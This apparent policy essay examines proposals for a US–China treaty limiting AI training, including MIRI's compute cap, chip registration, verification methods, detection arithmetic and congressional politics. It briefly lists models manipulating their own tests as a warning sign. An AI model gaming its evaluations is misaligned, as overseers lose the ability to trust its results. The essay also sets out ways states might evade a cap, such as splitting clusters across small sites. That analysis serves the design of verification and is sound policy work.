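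The most serious difference is that AI models can be copied. Witnesses can confirm that a missile has been destroyed, but a developer can delete a model in front of them and keep a copy elsewhere. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject a non-proliferation approach partly because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. They prefer to make society more resilient to misuse. Their objection is strongest against attempts to contain models that already exist. A limit on training would apply earlier, when a developer still needs many chips and a lot of power, although falling costs would weaken that limit too.

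Negotiators would also have to work faster than they did on missiles. The INF talks took six years, and AI can change greatly in that time. ChatGPT did not exist six years before the Geneva conference of 2026. A treaty that defined a dangerous model by today's training methods could be obsolete by the time it took effect. The American argument for rules that governments can update quickly is therefore stronger for AI than for many weapons, though a binding treaty can also let a technical body revise its thresholds.

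The comparison also creates political problems. Renata Dwan told Goldberg that some developing countries' suspicion of AI safety included a fear of another nuclear non-proliferation regime. A US–China limit that held every other country at its current level would confirm that fear and give India or the Gulf states a reason to train their own models outside the agreement.

Arms control theory is more encouraging about withdrawal. In *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament* (1962), Thomas Schelling argued that states without weapons would still deter one another, because each could rearm if the other did. Similarly, if the United States and China agreed to pause AI training, both would keep their chips and engineers. If both could resume within days, neither would gain much by leaving first. But if one had secretly prepared a large training run, it could gain a lead before the other had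 assembled the chips for its own.

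## Proposals for a treaty limiting AI development and how compliance could be checked

A pause in AI training would last only as long as each side could tell that the other had not secretly resumed, so treaty proposals have to cover how to check compliance as well as what to limit. So far the proposals come from researchers and companies, and neither Washington nor Beijing has taken one up.

The most detailed draft treaty is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote for MIRI, the American institute that wants an international halt to superintelligence development. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which is much narrower than the Trump administration's use of the term. They admit that the political will for their agreement does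 not exist yet and offer it as a goal to work towards in stages.

### MIRI's cap on training

| Training compute, in operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Inspectors must approve the run in advance |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Banned |

The cap of 10²⁴ is a tenth of the level at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and a hundredth of California's threshold. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about three times as much compute as the cap allows. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the cap below the frontier because nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model. Companies could keep running their existing models, and the monitoring body could allow exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

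A developer planning a training run between the two thresholds would have to hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute. One American and one Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing at the data centre. Either could refuse, so each country could block training runs by the other's companies, such as OpenAI or Alibaba. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and the monitoring body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities during training.

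MIRI's draft treaty avoids one weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention, which allows laboratories to keep a germ for some purposes but not others. Under the draft, the parties would presume that anyone who trained AI above the limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove a purpose.

The rules for chips support the cap on training. Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. The November 2026 US export rule on overseas data centres uses the same measure of capacity, but its limit is about 47 times higher. Governments would have 120 days to find and register every cluster above the 16-H100 limit. They would then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Owners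 could keep their chips, though some with small clusters might have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which other countries could join later. Council decisions would need consensus, and each member could veto decisions by the technical body that supervises chips, training and research. The head of that body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. This emergency power would let the rules keep up with the technology better than most treaties do. But the Council would also approve inspections of suspected violations, so negotiators would have to make sure a member accused of cheating could not block an inspection of itself.

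Other countries would have little say at first. A companion draft, *Article III*, would instead create an International Superintelligence Agency, with a conference of all the parties to set policy and elect the council. That might ease developing countries' suspicions, though it would probably slow decisions.

Limits on research are the most intrusive part. The parties would ban work on better AI chips and work that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. But *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) says that classifying AI research in the United States would be a "classic prior restraint", meaning the government would be censoring speech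 in advance, which American courts rarely allow.

Members would first respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt a dangerous project by other means. They would also refuse to sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. By the draft's estimate, a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, while a joint US–China pause might gain perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did.

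Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would end the American lead, cost industry money, expose some secrets and give governments powers they could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would find it absurd to accept them, especially since Scher and colleagues expect the halt might have to last for decades. Most of the disagreement about the draft comes from different estimates of this risk, and better inspections would not settle it.

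### Brakes, thresholds and audits

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, makes a less drastic proposal, in which Washington and Beijing would agree in advance on warning signs rather than negotiate how fast AI should develop. These signs could include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models manipulating their tests in more sophisticated ways, a sharp rise in biological or cyber abilities, or an unusual jump in chip use. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than the safeguards against it, developers would slow or pause specified steps.

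This would be easier to negotiate, because two governments that disagree about censorship and military AI can still agree that neither wants to lose control of a model. But it would be harder to check, because an inspector can count chips, whereas attempts to manipulate a test may leave traces only in a company's internal records. The parties would also have to judge whether safeguards were keeping up, and a government whose companies were ahead would be tempted to say they were.

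In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues focus on one of these signs, the automation of AI research. Once it passed a set threshold, governments would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety and into spreading existing AI. They are not certain that the benefits of such a slowdown would outweigh its drawbacks, so most of their recommendations are for preparation.

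OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different measure in November 2026. Developers would promise not to cross shared limits until researchers could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If a model typically gives the correct piece a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and a better model scores lower. Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* reports that Sam Altman endorsed the idea, but that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it would apply.

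A limit on perplexity would catch a developer that trained a strong model using too little compute to exceed MIRI's cap. However, both sides would need to test on the same secret text, since a developer that knew the text could train its model to predict it badly. The limit could also miss some gains in ability, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its perplexity.

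Independent auditors are central to the model that Martin and Kelly set out in two essays from November 2026. The first, *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. That is true in a trust dilemma if each expects restraint from the other, but not in a prisoner's dilemma without penalties. The second, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that the parties can verify, report and audit limits on how developers build and release frontier models. Such audits could give each country confidence in the other's restraint, provided that the results reached the other government and not just the company's board, as under the White House accord.

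Researchers also disagree about who should move first. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, think it may be good to start with American rules and then extend them abroad. They argue that this would slow Chinese companies too, since they would have less to distill or steal. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China to get a mutual deal. MIRI's cap might leave China permanently in second place, because it would let each country keep its existing models, and the best ones are American.

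### Sabotage instead of a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on threats instead of an agreement. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if it saw that the rival was about to gain dominance. The state might start with spying and covert interference in training, go on to cyberattacks on power or cooling, and finally bomb the data centres. If every government expects this, none has much reason to try for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the great powers.

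Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's plan, under which governments threaten to attack rivals' AI projects, is attractive because it needs no signed agreement. MIRI's draft treaty also relies on a threat to disrupt projects as a last resort. But a treaty would first define which training runs were forbidden and give an accused government a chance to show inspectors that it had done nothing wrong. Without a treaty, a government has to guess how much progress its rival will tolerate. AI improves gradually, so there may be no obvious moment at which to attack, and a mistaken attack on a nuclear-armed country could start a war. The threat of attack also encourages governments to bury their data centres and hide their research, which would make any later treaty harder to verify.

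### How likely detection has to be

Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She writes that the aim should be to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that complying becomes the rational choice.

Suppose that a state gains *G* from a secret training run if nobody detects it and loses *L* if somebody does, compared with complying. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*. The state does at least as well by complying when this is zero or less, which means that

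*p* ≥ *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If the prize, *G*, and the penalty, *L*, are both 10, a 50 percent chance of detection is enough. If *G* rises to 90 and *L* stays at 10, the chance must be 90 percent.

A heavier penalty can make up for weaker detection. With a prize of 90 and a detection chance of 70 percent, the penalty *L* would have to be at least 90 × 0.3 / 0.7, or about 39, to deter cheating. The penalty includes sanctions and the rival's decision to resume its own training, but it works as a deterrent only if the cheat expects the other side to impose it.

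Like the payoff for racing in the earlier games, *G* depends on whether a government expects to control the model it builds. If it expects the model to let it dominate the world, hardly any inspection system could deter it. Evidence that AI is dangerous can therefore help a treaty as much as better inspections.

Several methods together can reach the required chance of detecting a violation even if none reaches it alone. If three independent methods had a 40, 30 and 50 percent chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 79 percent (1 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5). The combined chance would be lower if the same deception could defeat more than one method.

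### Finding the chips

Inspectors would first need to know how many AI chips there are and who has them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that the main companies in the supply chain register their production facilities with a central verifier. There are only a few such companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the memory they need. A register of new chips needs little new technology, and governments could start one now. The register would miss smuggled chips and chips sold before it began. China could also hide some of its domestic production unless inspectors had access to its factories.

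Satellites and electricity records can help find undeclared data centres. An H100 chip uses up to 700 watts, and servers and cooling roughly double that, so 10,000 of them need about 15 megawatts. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably already find sites of that size. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and below 100 the search may become quite difficult. Satellites also cannot show whether chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

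Inspectors would need to enter AI data centres to install cameras that could show whether anyone had added, removed or altered chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency already has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, so the equipment exists, but no agreement gives foreign inspectors the right to install it in an AI data centre. There are also few people to carry out inspections. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* reports that America's main testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, against nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. It also reports that many of China's best experts work at research institutes with no power to demand access to companies' most advanced models.

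### Checking what the chips are doing

Training a large model requires chips to exchange much more data than running one does. Inspectors could therefore connect the chips with slow cables that allow a company to serve its customers but not to train a new frontier model. They could also compare a site's power use and heat output with the work its operator declared. This approach could begin soon at declared sites, but new training methods that need less communication between chips would weaken it.

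The operator could also keep a record of every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample to see whether they got the same results. If 10 of 1,000 declared jobs were false, inspectors who reran 100 at random would have about a 65 percent chance of picking at least one of the ten. Rerunning jobs cannot reveal one that the operator never declared, so inspectors would also have to account for all the chips' working time. Researchers are still developing these methods. Under MIRI's draft, the owner would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

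Mechanisms built into chips could reduce the need for inspection visits by recording what the chips had computed or by stopping them from working in a large cluster without permission. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing mechanisms that could resist a capable government trying to cheat undetected would take two to five years. Adding them to existing chips might take another one or two years. Weaker versions could be ready within months, but an operator might get around them. Even a perfect mechanism would not cover untracked chips that never received it.

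Whistleblowers, interviews and spies can already be used to check compliance, and they can reveal things that counting chips cannot, such as a new algorithm or an order to falsify records. A secret frontier project would probably need hundreds of skilled people, any of whom might reveal it. But the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for years despite its size. An intelligence agency may also be unable to publish its evidence without exposing the source.

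Some Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on these problems together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will require more research and testing. The two governments could support such work without agreeing on any limit. The dialogue and incident channel they agreed on in September include no means of verification (War on the Rocks, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026).

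### Catching a secret run in time

Inspectors would need to find a secret cluster before it finished training a model, because its owner could copy the model as soon as training ended. They would have less time to find a larger cluster, because it would train faster. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. The other times in this table are calculated from that estimate, assuming that larger clusters are equally efficient.

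| H100s | How hard to find, in the draft's estimate | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Likely to be challenging | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | May start to become quite difficult | 117 days | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably relatively easy | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |

By these figures, MIRI's cap would be very hard to enforce exactly, because a thousand chips, which inspectors might never find, could exceed it in under two weeks. Any cluster small enough to stay hidden would need years to finish a run a hundred times the size of the cap. A higher cap would therefore be easier to enforce, but it would leave less room for error about which models are dangerous.

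Suppose a government hides 10,000 H100s and starts a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which takes 117 days. If inspectors and spies together have a 20 percent chance of finding the site in any month, their chance of finding it before the run ends is 1 − 0.8^3.9, or about 58 percent. This would deter a state whose prize *G* equaled the penalty *L*, but not one whose prize was nine times the penalty. The chance of detection within a year would be 93 percent, but by then the model would have existed for eight months.

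The other side also needs time to respond. If it took a month to confirm the evidence and stop the run, inspectors would have to find the site within 87 days of the run's start, and would have only a 48 percent chance of doing so. But the government might need six months to build the site and install the chips. If inspectors were as likely to notice the site in each of those months as during the run, their chance of finding it before the run ended would rise to 89 percent. This is a good reason to track chips before anyone installs them.

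### Cheaper training and better use of old models

The compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. If this continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years. That is below the level at which MIRI's draft requires approval, and 16 unregistered H100s could complete the training in about a week.

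The parties could lower the cap each year, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, so Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research. The trend would probably slow under a treaty even if some researchers ignored the ban, since many improvements came from companies running large and expensive experiments. But progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, produced roughly two years' worth of improvement at once. A similar discovery could make a previously safe threshold dangerous before inspectors knew about it.

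Models can also improve after their main training. The draft's limit of 10²³ operations for further training addresses part of this problem, but 16 unregistered H100s could reach it in about 73 days. Inspectors would have to add up successive runs on the same model to prevent a developer from evading the limit by splitting one large run into several small ones. Reinforcement learning may be hard to detect because much of it consists of running the model to produce attempts, which resembles ordinary use.

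A developer can also improve an existing model without training it, by giving it better tools or more computing time per task. MIRI's draft does not count this as training. MIRI judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. That judgment may not hold for long, since Pachocki warned that AI could accelerate its own development as soon as 2027. A treaty signed after AI reaches that point would also have to control how people use models, and inspectors would have to look at much more private information.

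A developer could also evade the cap by dividing a cluster among many sites. A hundred offices with 15 H100s each would have 1,500 chips, worth about $47 million at the 2025 price, and each office would stay below the registration limit. Even if the chips worked together at only a tenth of normal efficiency, they would pass 10²⁴ operations in 78 days. Connecting them this way would be illegal under the draft, but an inspector who visited one office would see nothing wrong. Purchase records, heavy network traffic between the offices or an employee might reveal the scheme. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take the same offices about 21 years, so this method is much better suited to breaking MIRI's cap than to training a new frontier model.

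No treaty could recall the models that developers have already released. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and anyone can download many of them. The parties could limit large modifications to these models, but people would keep using them and making small changes. Each more capable open-weight model released before an agreement gives a party that later cheats a better starting point. Both governments could promise to test such models before publication without agreeing to a cap on training or a worldwide search for chips.

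## Political obstacles to binding limits

Even if inspectors could find every large cluster of chips, the United States and China would still have to agree on how much training each may do. Enough politicians in Washington would also have to support the agreement.

### Equal caps and proportional caps

Suppose American developers have 12 units of computing power for training frontier models and Chinese developers have 4. The numbers are illustrative.

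| Rule | US | China | Who gives up what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both capped at 4 | 4 | 4 | The US gives up two-thirds, China nothing |
| Both capped at 8 | 8 | 4, free to grow to 8 | The US gives up a third, China nothing until it has doubled |
| Both cut by half | 6 | 2 | Each gives up half, and the US still has three times as much |
| Both frozen | 12 | 4 | Nobody cuts, but China gives up its chance to catch up |

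Under either equal cap, only American developers have to cut, and they lose some or all of their lead. The proportional cut requires the same percentage from both countries, but it would legally bind China to stay behind. Changing the numbers doesn't help, because any rule would either let China catch up or preserve the American lead.

Limits on navies faced political obstacles a century ago. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let Japan have three tons of battleships for every five that the United States or Britain had. The treaty ended a building race, but many Japanese officers resented the ratio. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits expired two years later.

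American senators have also been unhappy with arms limits that favoured the other side. The SALT interim agreement of 1972 allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 land-based missile launchers and the United States 1,054. American negotiators could accept this because the United States led in bombers and in warheads per missile. Congress approved the agreement but asked the president not to accept lower limits than the Soviet Union's in any later treaty.

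SALT also suggests a possible compromise, since the United States and the Soviet Union were ahead in different things. In AI, Washington could accept an equal cap on the largest training runs but keep its larger stock of chips for running models, while China could accept inspections in return for easier access to foreign chips. A cap somewhat above anything either country has trained would initially restrict neither, though the leader would reach it first. An end date would also help, because the follower would be accepting the cap for a few years rather than indefinitely.

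Voters may not share their government's view of which country is ahead in AI. Pew Research Center (2026) asked American adults in June which country was more advanced in developing it. Thirty-six percent said China and 12 percent said the United States, while 18 percent thought they were level and a third were unsure. A president who agreed to freeze both countries where they stand would have to convince many people that he wasn't accepting second place.

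### Votes in Washington

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. After the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, Democrats hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, and a recount on 3 December gave them their 260th House seat, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. The table is based on every member voting and every Democrat voting in favour.

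| Step | Votes required | Democrats | Republicans still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty, Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Ordinary bill, to end debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Overriding a veto, House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Overriding a veto, Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Winning over eleven senators from the other party is difficult, but it has happened. In 1997, under a Democratic president, a Republican-majority Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention 74 to 26. Two years later it rejected a ban on nuclear tests, which got only 48 votes. A Republican president might find it easier to get a treaty approved, since senators of his own party would be less afraid to follow him. But only the president can submit a treaty to the Senate, and Trump opposes anything that would "control or stifle" AI.

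A president can also make an agreement on his own authority, and his successor can cancel it the same way. China was a party to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which President Obama joined without a Senate vote and President Trump left in 2018. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so Chinese leaders would have to consider whether any promise he made would last longer than two years.

Ratification gives limited protection against withdrawal by a later president. The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5, and Trump still withdrew from it without asking the Senate. Congress could instead approve an agreement by ordinary law, as it did with the SALT interim agreement, and give an agency the power to enforce its limits. A later president could leave the agreement, but the limits would remain in domestic law until Congress repealed them. This route needs 60 Senate votes instead of 67.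 Legislation might be necessary anyway, because signing an agreement with China does not by itself give a president the power to stop a company's training run.

The midterms improved the chances of federal safety rules more than the chances of a cap. Democrats will control the agenda and investigations of the new Congress once it meets on 3 January 2027, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). The new House members include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI law. But before the election, Trump said he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, though he later mentioned healthcare as a possible exception.

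It is also unclear how much AI affected the election result. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes the result as a warning to politicians who side with the AI industry. The AP voter survey summarized in Outlook India's *A Third Impeachment?* (2026) points mainly to other causes. About six in ten voters were very concerned about grocery prices, and many blamed Trump's tariffs and the war with Iran for rising costs. A senator elected because of food prices would have no clear mandate from voters on limits to AI training.

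### What the companies and investors spend

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the watchdog group POGO. POGO puts their total since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, roughly half of it from 2026. The quarterly figure is uncertain because Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) adds up the companies' own filings and gets $5.79 million, a difference it attributes to the companies' use of two accounting methods. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

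Not all of this money is spent opposing regulation. OpenAI's lobbying topics included safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. Companies that agree with each other to slow down may be breaking competition law, so an exemption could make restraint easier.

Election spending was much larger. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, wants light federal regulation and spent at least $54 million on the midterms. Public First, whose backers include Anthropic and Dario Amodei, wants stricter rules and says it spent more than $63 million. These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which also gives each group's results:

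| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |

The win rates are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. The Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan is more informative. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had written New York's law on frontier models, and he lost even though Public First spent $15 million to help him. Any state legislator considering a similar bill will have noticed. Bores thinks the spending drew more attention to AI as an issue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

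The threat then seemed to weaken. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that such groups were changing tactics in the face of a bipartisan backlash. By late October, they had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI staff protested. A Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina lost despite more than $4 million from the network. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress will now be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI money.

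He may be right about winning elections, but a group needs far fewer allies to block a law. Forty-one senators can block an ordinary bill, and 34 can block a treaty. According to NDTV Profit, legislation is much easier to stop or dilute than to pass. Both funds also promote AI and get much of their money from people in the technology industry. Public First seeks stricter regulation, but that does not amount to a cap on training, so no comparably wealthy group is backing a cap in Congress.

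The industry's size protects it even without lobbyists. Infobae puts Nvidia's market value at about $6 trillion, up from $1.2 trillion at the end of 2023. If news of a training cap cut Nvidia's share price by 10 percent, investors would lose about $600 billion, and many American pension savers own the stock through index funds. Construction workers, power companies and towns that collect taxes from data centres would also have reasons to object. Yet Democrats campaigned against data centres and won in Texas and Ohio, which have some of the biggest projects. Local projects evidently don't always win voters' support for the industry, though that might change if the stock market fell sharply.

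### Different fears call for different laws

Many people who want AI regulated are not worried about the danger that a training cap addresses. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival, but the university's Brian O'Neill added that they worried much more about people using AI to harm others. Other voters want to protect jobs, children or the local water supply. Forty-three cities voted in November to restrict data centres, which they can do without China's agreement. Workers who fear being replaced would gain little from a treaty that leaves existing models running.

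A politician can therefore respond to public concern about AI for years without restricting frontier training. The broad coalition may still help, because a law on company reporting or whistleblowers could address very different fears and would give officials the information they would need to enforce a cap.

Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told Goldberg that developing countries' interest in AI as a tool for development grew out of years of economic setbacks, from the 2008 recession to the pandemic. The government of a country with too few doctors will judge a limit on AI partly by whether it delays medical AI that its people could use.

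The US and China could reach an agreement without the votes of Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, but they would need these countries' help because developers trying to avoid a cap could use data centres there. The three countries have little reason to refuse the investment if the agreement gives them nothing. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries without nuclear weapons a right to peaceful nuclear technology. An AI treaty could similarly offer cheap access to existing models, and the US and China would give up less that way than by letting every country train new ones.

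### Treaties take years

The compute needed for a given level of AI capability has been falling about threefold a year. The last column below shows how far it would fall in the time some earlier agreements took, if that rate continued.

| Agreement | Formal talks began | In force | Fall in compute over the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START (nuclear arms) | May 2009 | February 2011 | 7-fold |
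| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | December 1986 | January 1989 | 10-fold |
| SALT interim agreement | November 1969 | October 1972 | 24-fold |
| INF Treaty | November 1981 | June 1988 | 1,300-fold |

If a treaty took as long as the INF Treaty to negotiate and bring into force, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations to train when talks opened would need only about 8 × 10²² when the treaty took effect. That is below MIRI's proposed cap, and 16 H100 chips could train the model in about two months. Training requirements may not keep falling at this rate for that long, but even three years of such declines would undermine most thresholds. Companies also move faster than diplomats. OpenAI released two flagship models in the autumn of 2026 while the US and Chinese governments were still arranging their first exchange of views.

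The United States and Russia negotiated New START quickly because it replaced an earlier treaty, and both sides already had inspectors, definitions and habits of exchanging data. Governments could prepare for AI in the same way by agreeing now on how to count chips and define a training run. They would then have less to negotiate if they later wanted a cap.

### The case against limits on principle

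Some opponents would reject a cap even if China signed it, inspectors could enforce it and the Senate approved it, partly because they think delaying AI would itself do harm. Marc Andreessen argued in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of 2023 that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths from disease, accidents and war that AI could have prevented. About 60 million people die each year. If more advanced AI would prevent even 1 percent of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 600,000 preventable deaths. Politicians tend to overlook such losses because voters can see a disaster, whereas nobody can identify the people who would have lived if a cure had arrived sooner.

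Opponents of a pause also argue that it would delay learning how to control very capable models. Engineers made aircraft and medicines safer mostly by building them, finding faults and correcting them, and on this view nobody can learn to control a very capable model by studying weaker ones. Chips would continue to accumulate during the pause, so when it ended, developers could make a sudden jump that is more dangerous than steady progress. Defenders also need good models to protect hospitals and power grids from criminals who will ignore any treaty.

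A libertarian can accept that AI is risky and still think a cap is more dangerous, because it would concentrate power. To enforce it, officials would have to know who owns large numbers of chips and what the chips are used for, and perhaps restrict what researchers may publish. Governments seldom give such powers back. A cap would also protect the few companies with the best existing models from new competitors, and let two governments, one of them a dictatorship, decide what everyone else may build.

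Much of this is persuasive against a halt of several decades. It is weaker if a single mistake could kill everyone, because people must survive an accident to learn from it. With 8 billion people alive, a one-year delay that led to 600,000 deaths would save more lives on average than it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 13,000. Supporters of a cap think this condition is easy to meet. Opponents reply that nobody has shown that a pause would reduce the risk at all, and that a small invented probability can justify almost any restriction. Neither side has data that would settle the dispute.

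### What Americans tell pollsters

Public opinion is the main political force in favour of limits. In an AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent said "about right" and 8 percent said "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that most Americans want to slow AI but not stop it.

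When a Quinnipiac poll asked what should happen to powerful AI while people assess its safety, 30 percent of respondents wanted to pause development, 47 percent wanted to slow it, 14 percent wanted to keep the current pace, and 5 percent wanted to speed it up. But 69 percent also thought it important to keep competing with China, according to elbalad.news' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

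Some polls have asked people to choose between AI safety and staying ahead of China. In April, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they would want stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most did, and that more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. In September, YouGov asked voters to choose between working with China to reduce AI risks and winning the race as soon as possible. According to China Review News Agency, 85 percent chose working with China, and about three-quarters of Republicans favoured cooperation. The poll was commissioned by ReThink Media and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which campaigns to reduce such risks.

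Question wording changes these results a good deal. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, likely voters favoured oversight in all eight versions of a question, but support ranged from 59 to 78 percent. The institute, which advocates AI regulation, also found that 57 percent favoured banning a local data centre when the alternative was one operating without AI rules, but 38 percent did when the alternative was one with safeguards. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports support for a bill that would also ban superintelligence. That support might fall too if voters could choose strict testing instead.

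None of these questions described a treaty with Chinese inspectors in American data centres, but an older survey suggests how opponents would campaign against one. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found that 74 percent of Americans did not trust China's Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI. After people considered the threat of China taking the lead, the share who wanted AI developed as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33 percent. That is still a minority, but voters would hear such messages for months during a ratification fight. The natural answer to this distrust would be verification, since a treaty with inspections does not require anyone to trust Beijing.

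AI has not yet become a partisan issue. Matt Levendusky of the Annenberg Public Policy Center calls the lack of polarization striking and thinks either party could benefit by convincing the public that it has the right approach. A partisan gap may be opening, though. In an AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats said AI was moving too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. If Democrats champion limits, Republican senators, whose votes are needed, will find it harder to support them.

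### Would a crisis change positions?

Crises have prompted rival countries to reach agreements before. The United States and the Soviet Union had discussed a nuclear test ban since 1958 with little success. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, they set up a hotline the following June and agreed on a partial ban in July, after less than two weeks of final talks. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and within six months governments had adopted a treaty requiring countries to warn each other of nuclear accidents.

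These cases also show what kind of agreement to expect after a frightening event. After Chernobyl, governments agreed to a duty to warn but not to an international cap on reactors. The partial test ban left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect, and both countries continued them. In each case diplomats chose a measure that they already knew how to check or that demanded little of their countries. Governments responded similarly to the AI incidents of 2026, with a warning channel and voluntary audits.

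A larger accident could build more support for binding limits, but it could also make the race worse. If an AI agent shut down a power grid and each government suspected the other, both might develop AI faster. Even an obvious accident could lead Washington to conclude that it needs better models for defence. A crisis is most likely to help if both sides can see that it was an accident and negotiators already have a draft agreement ready.

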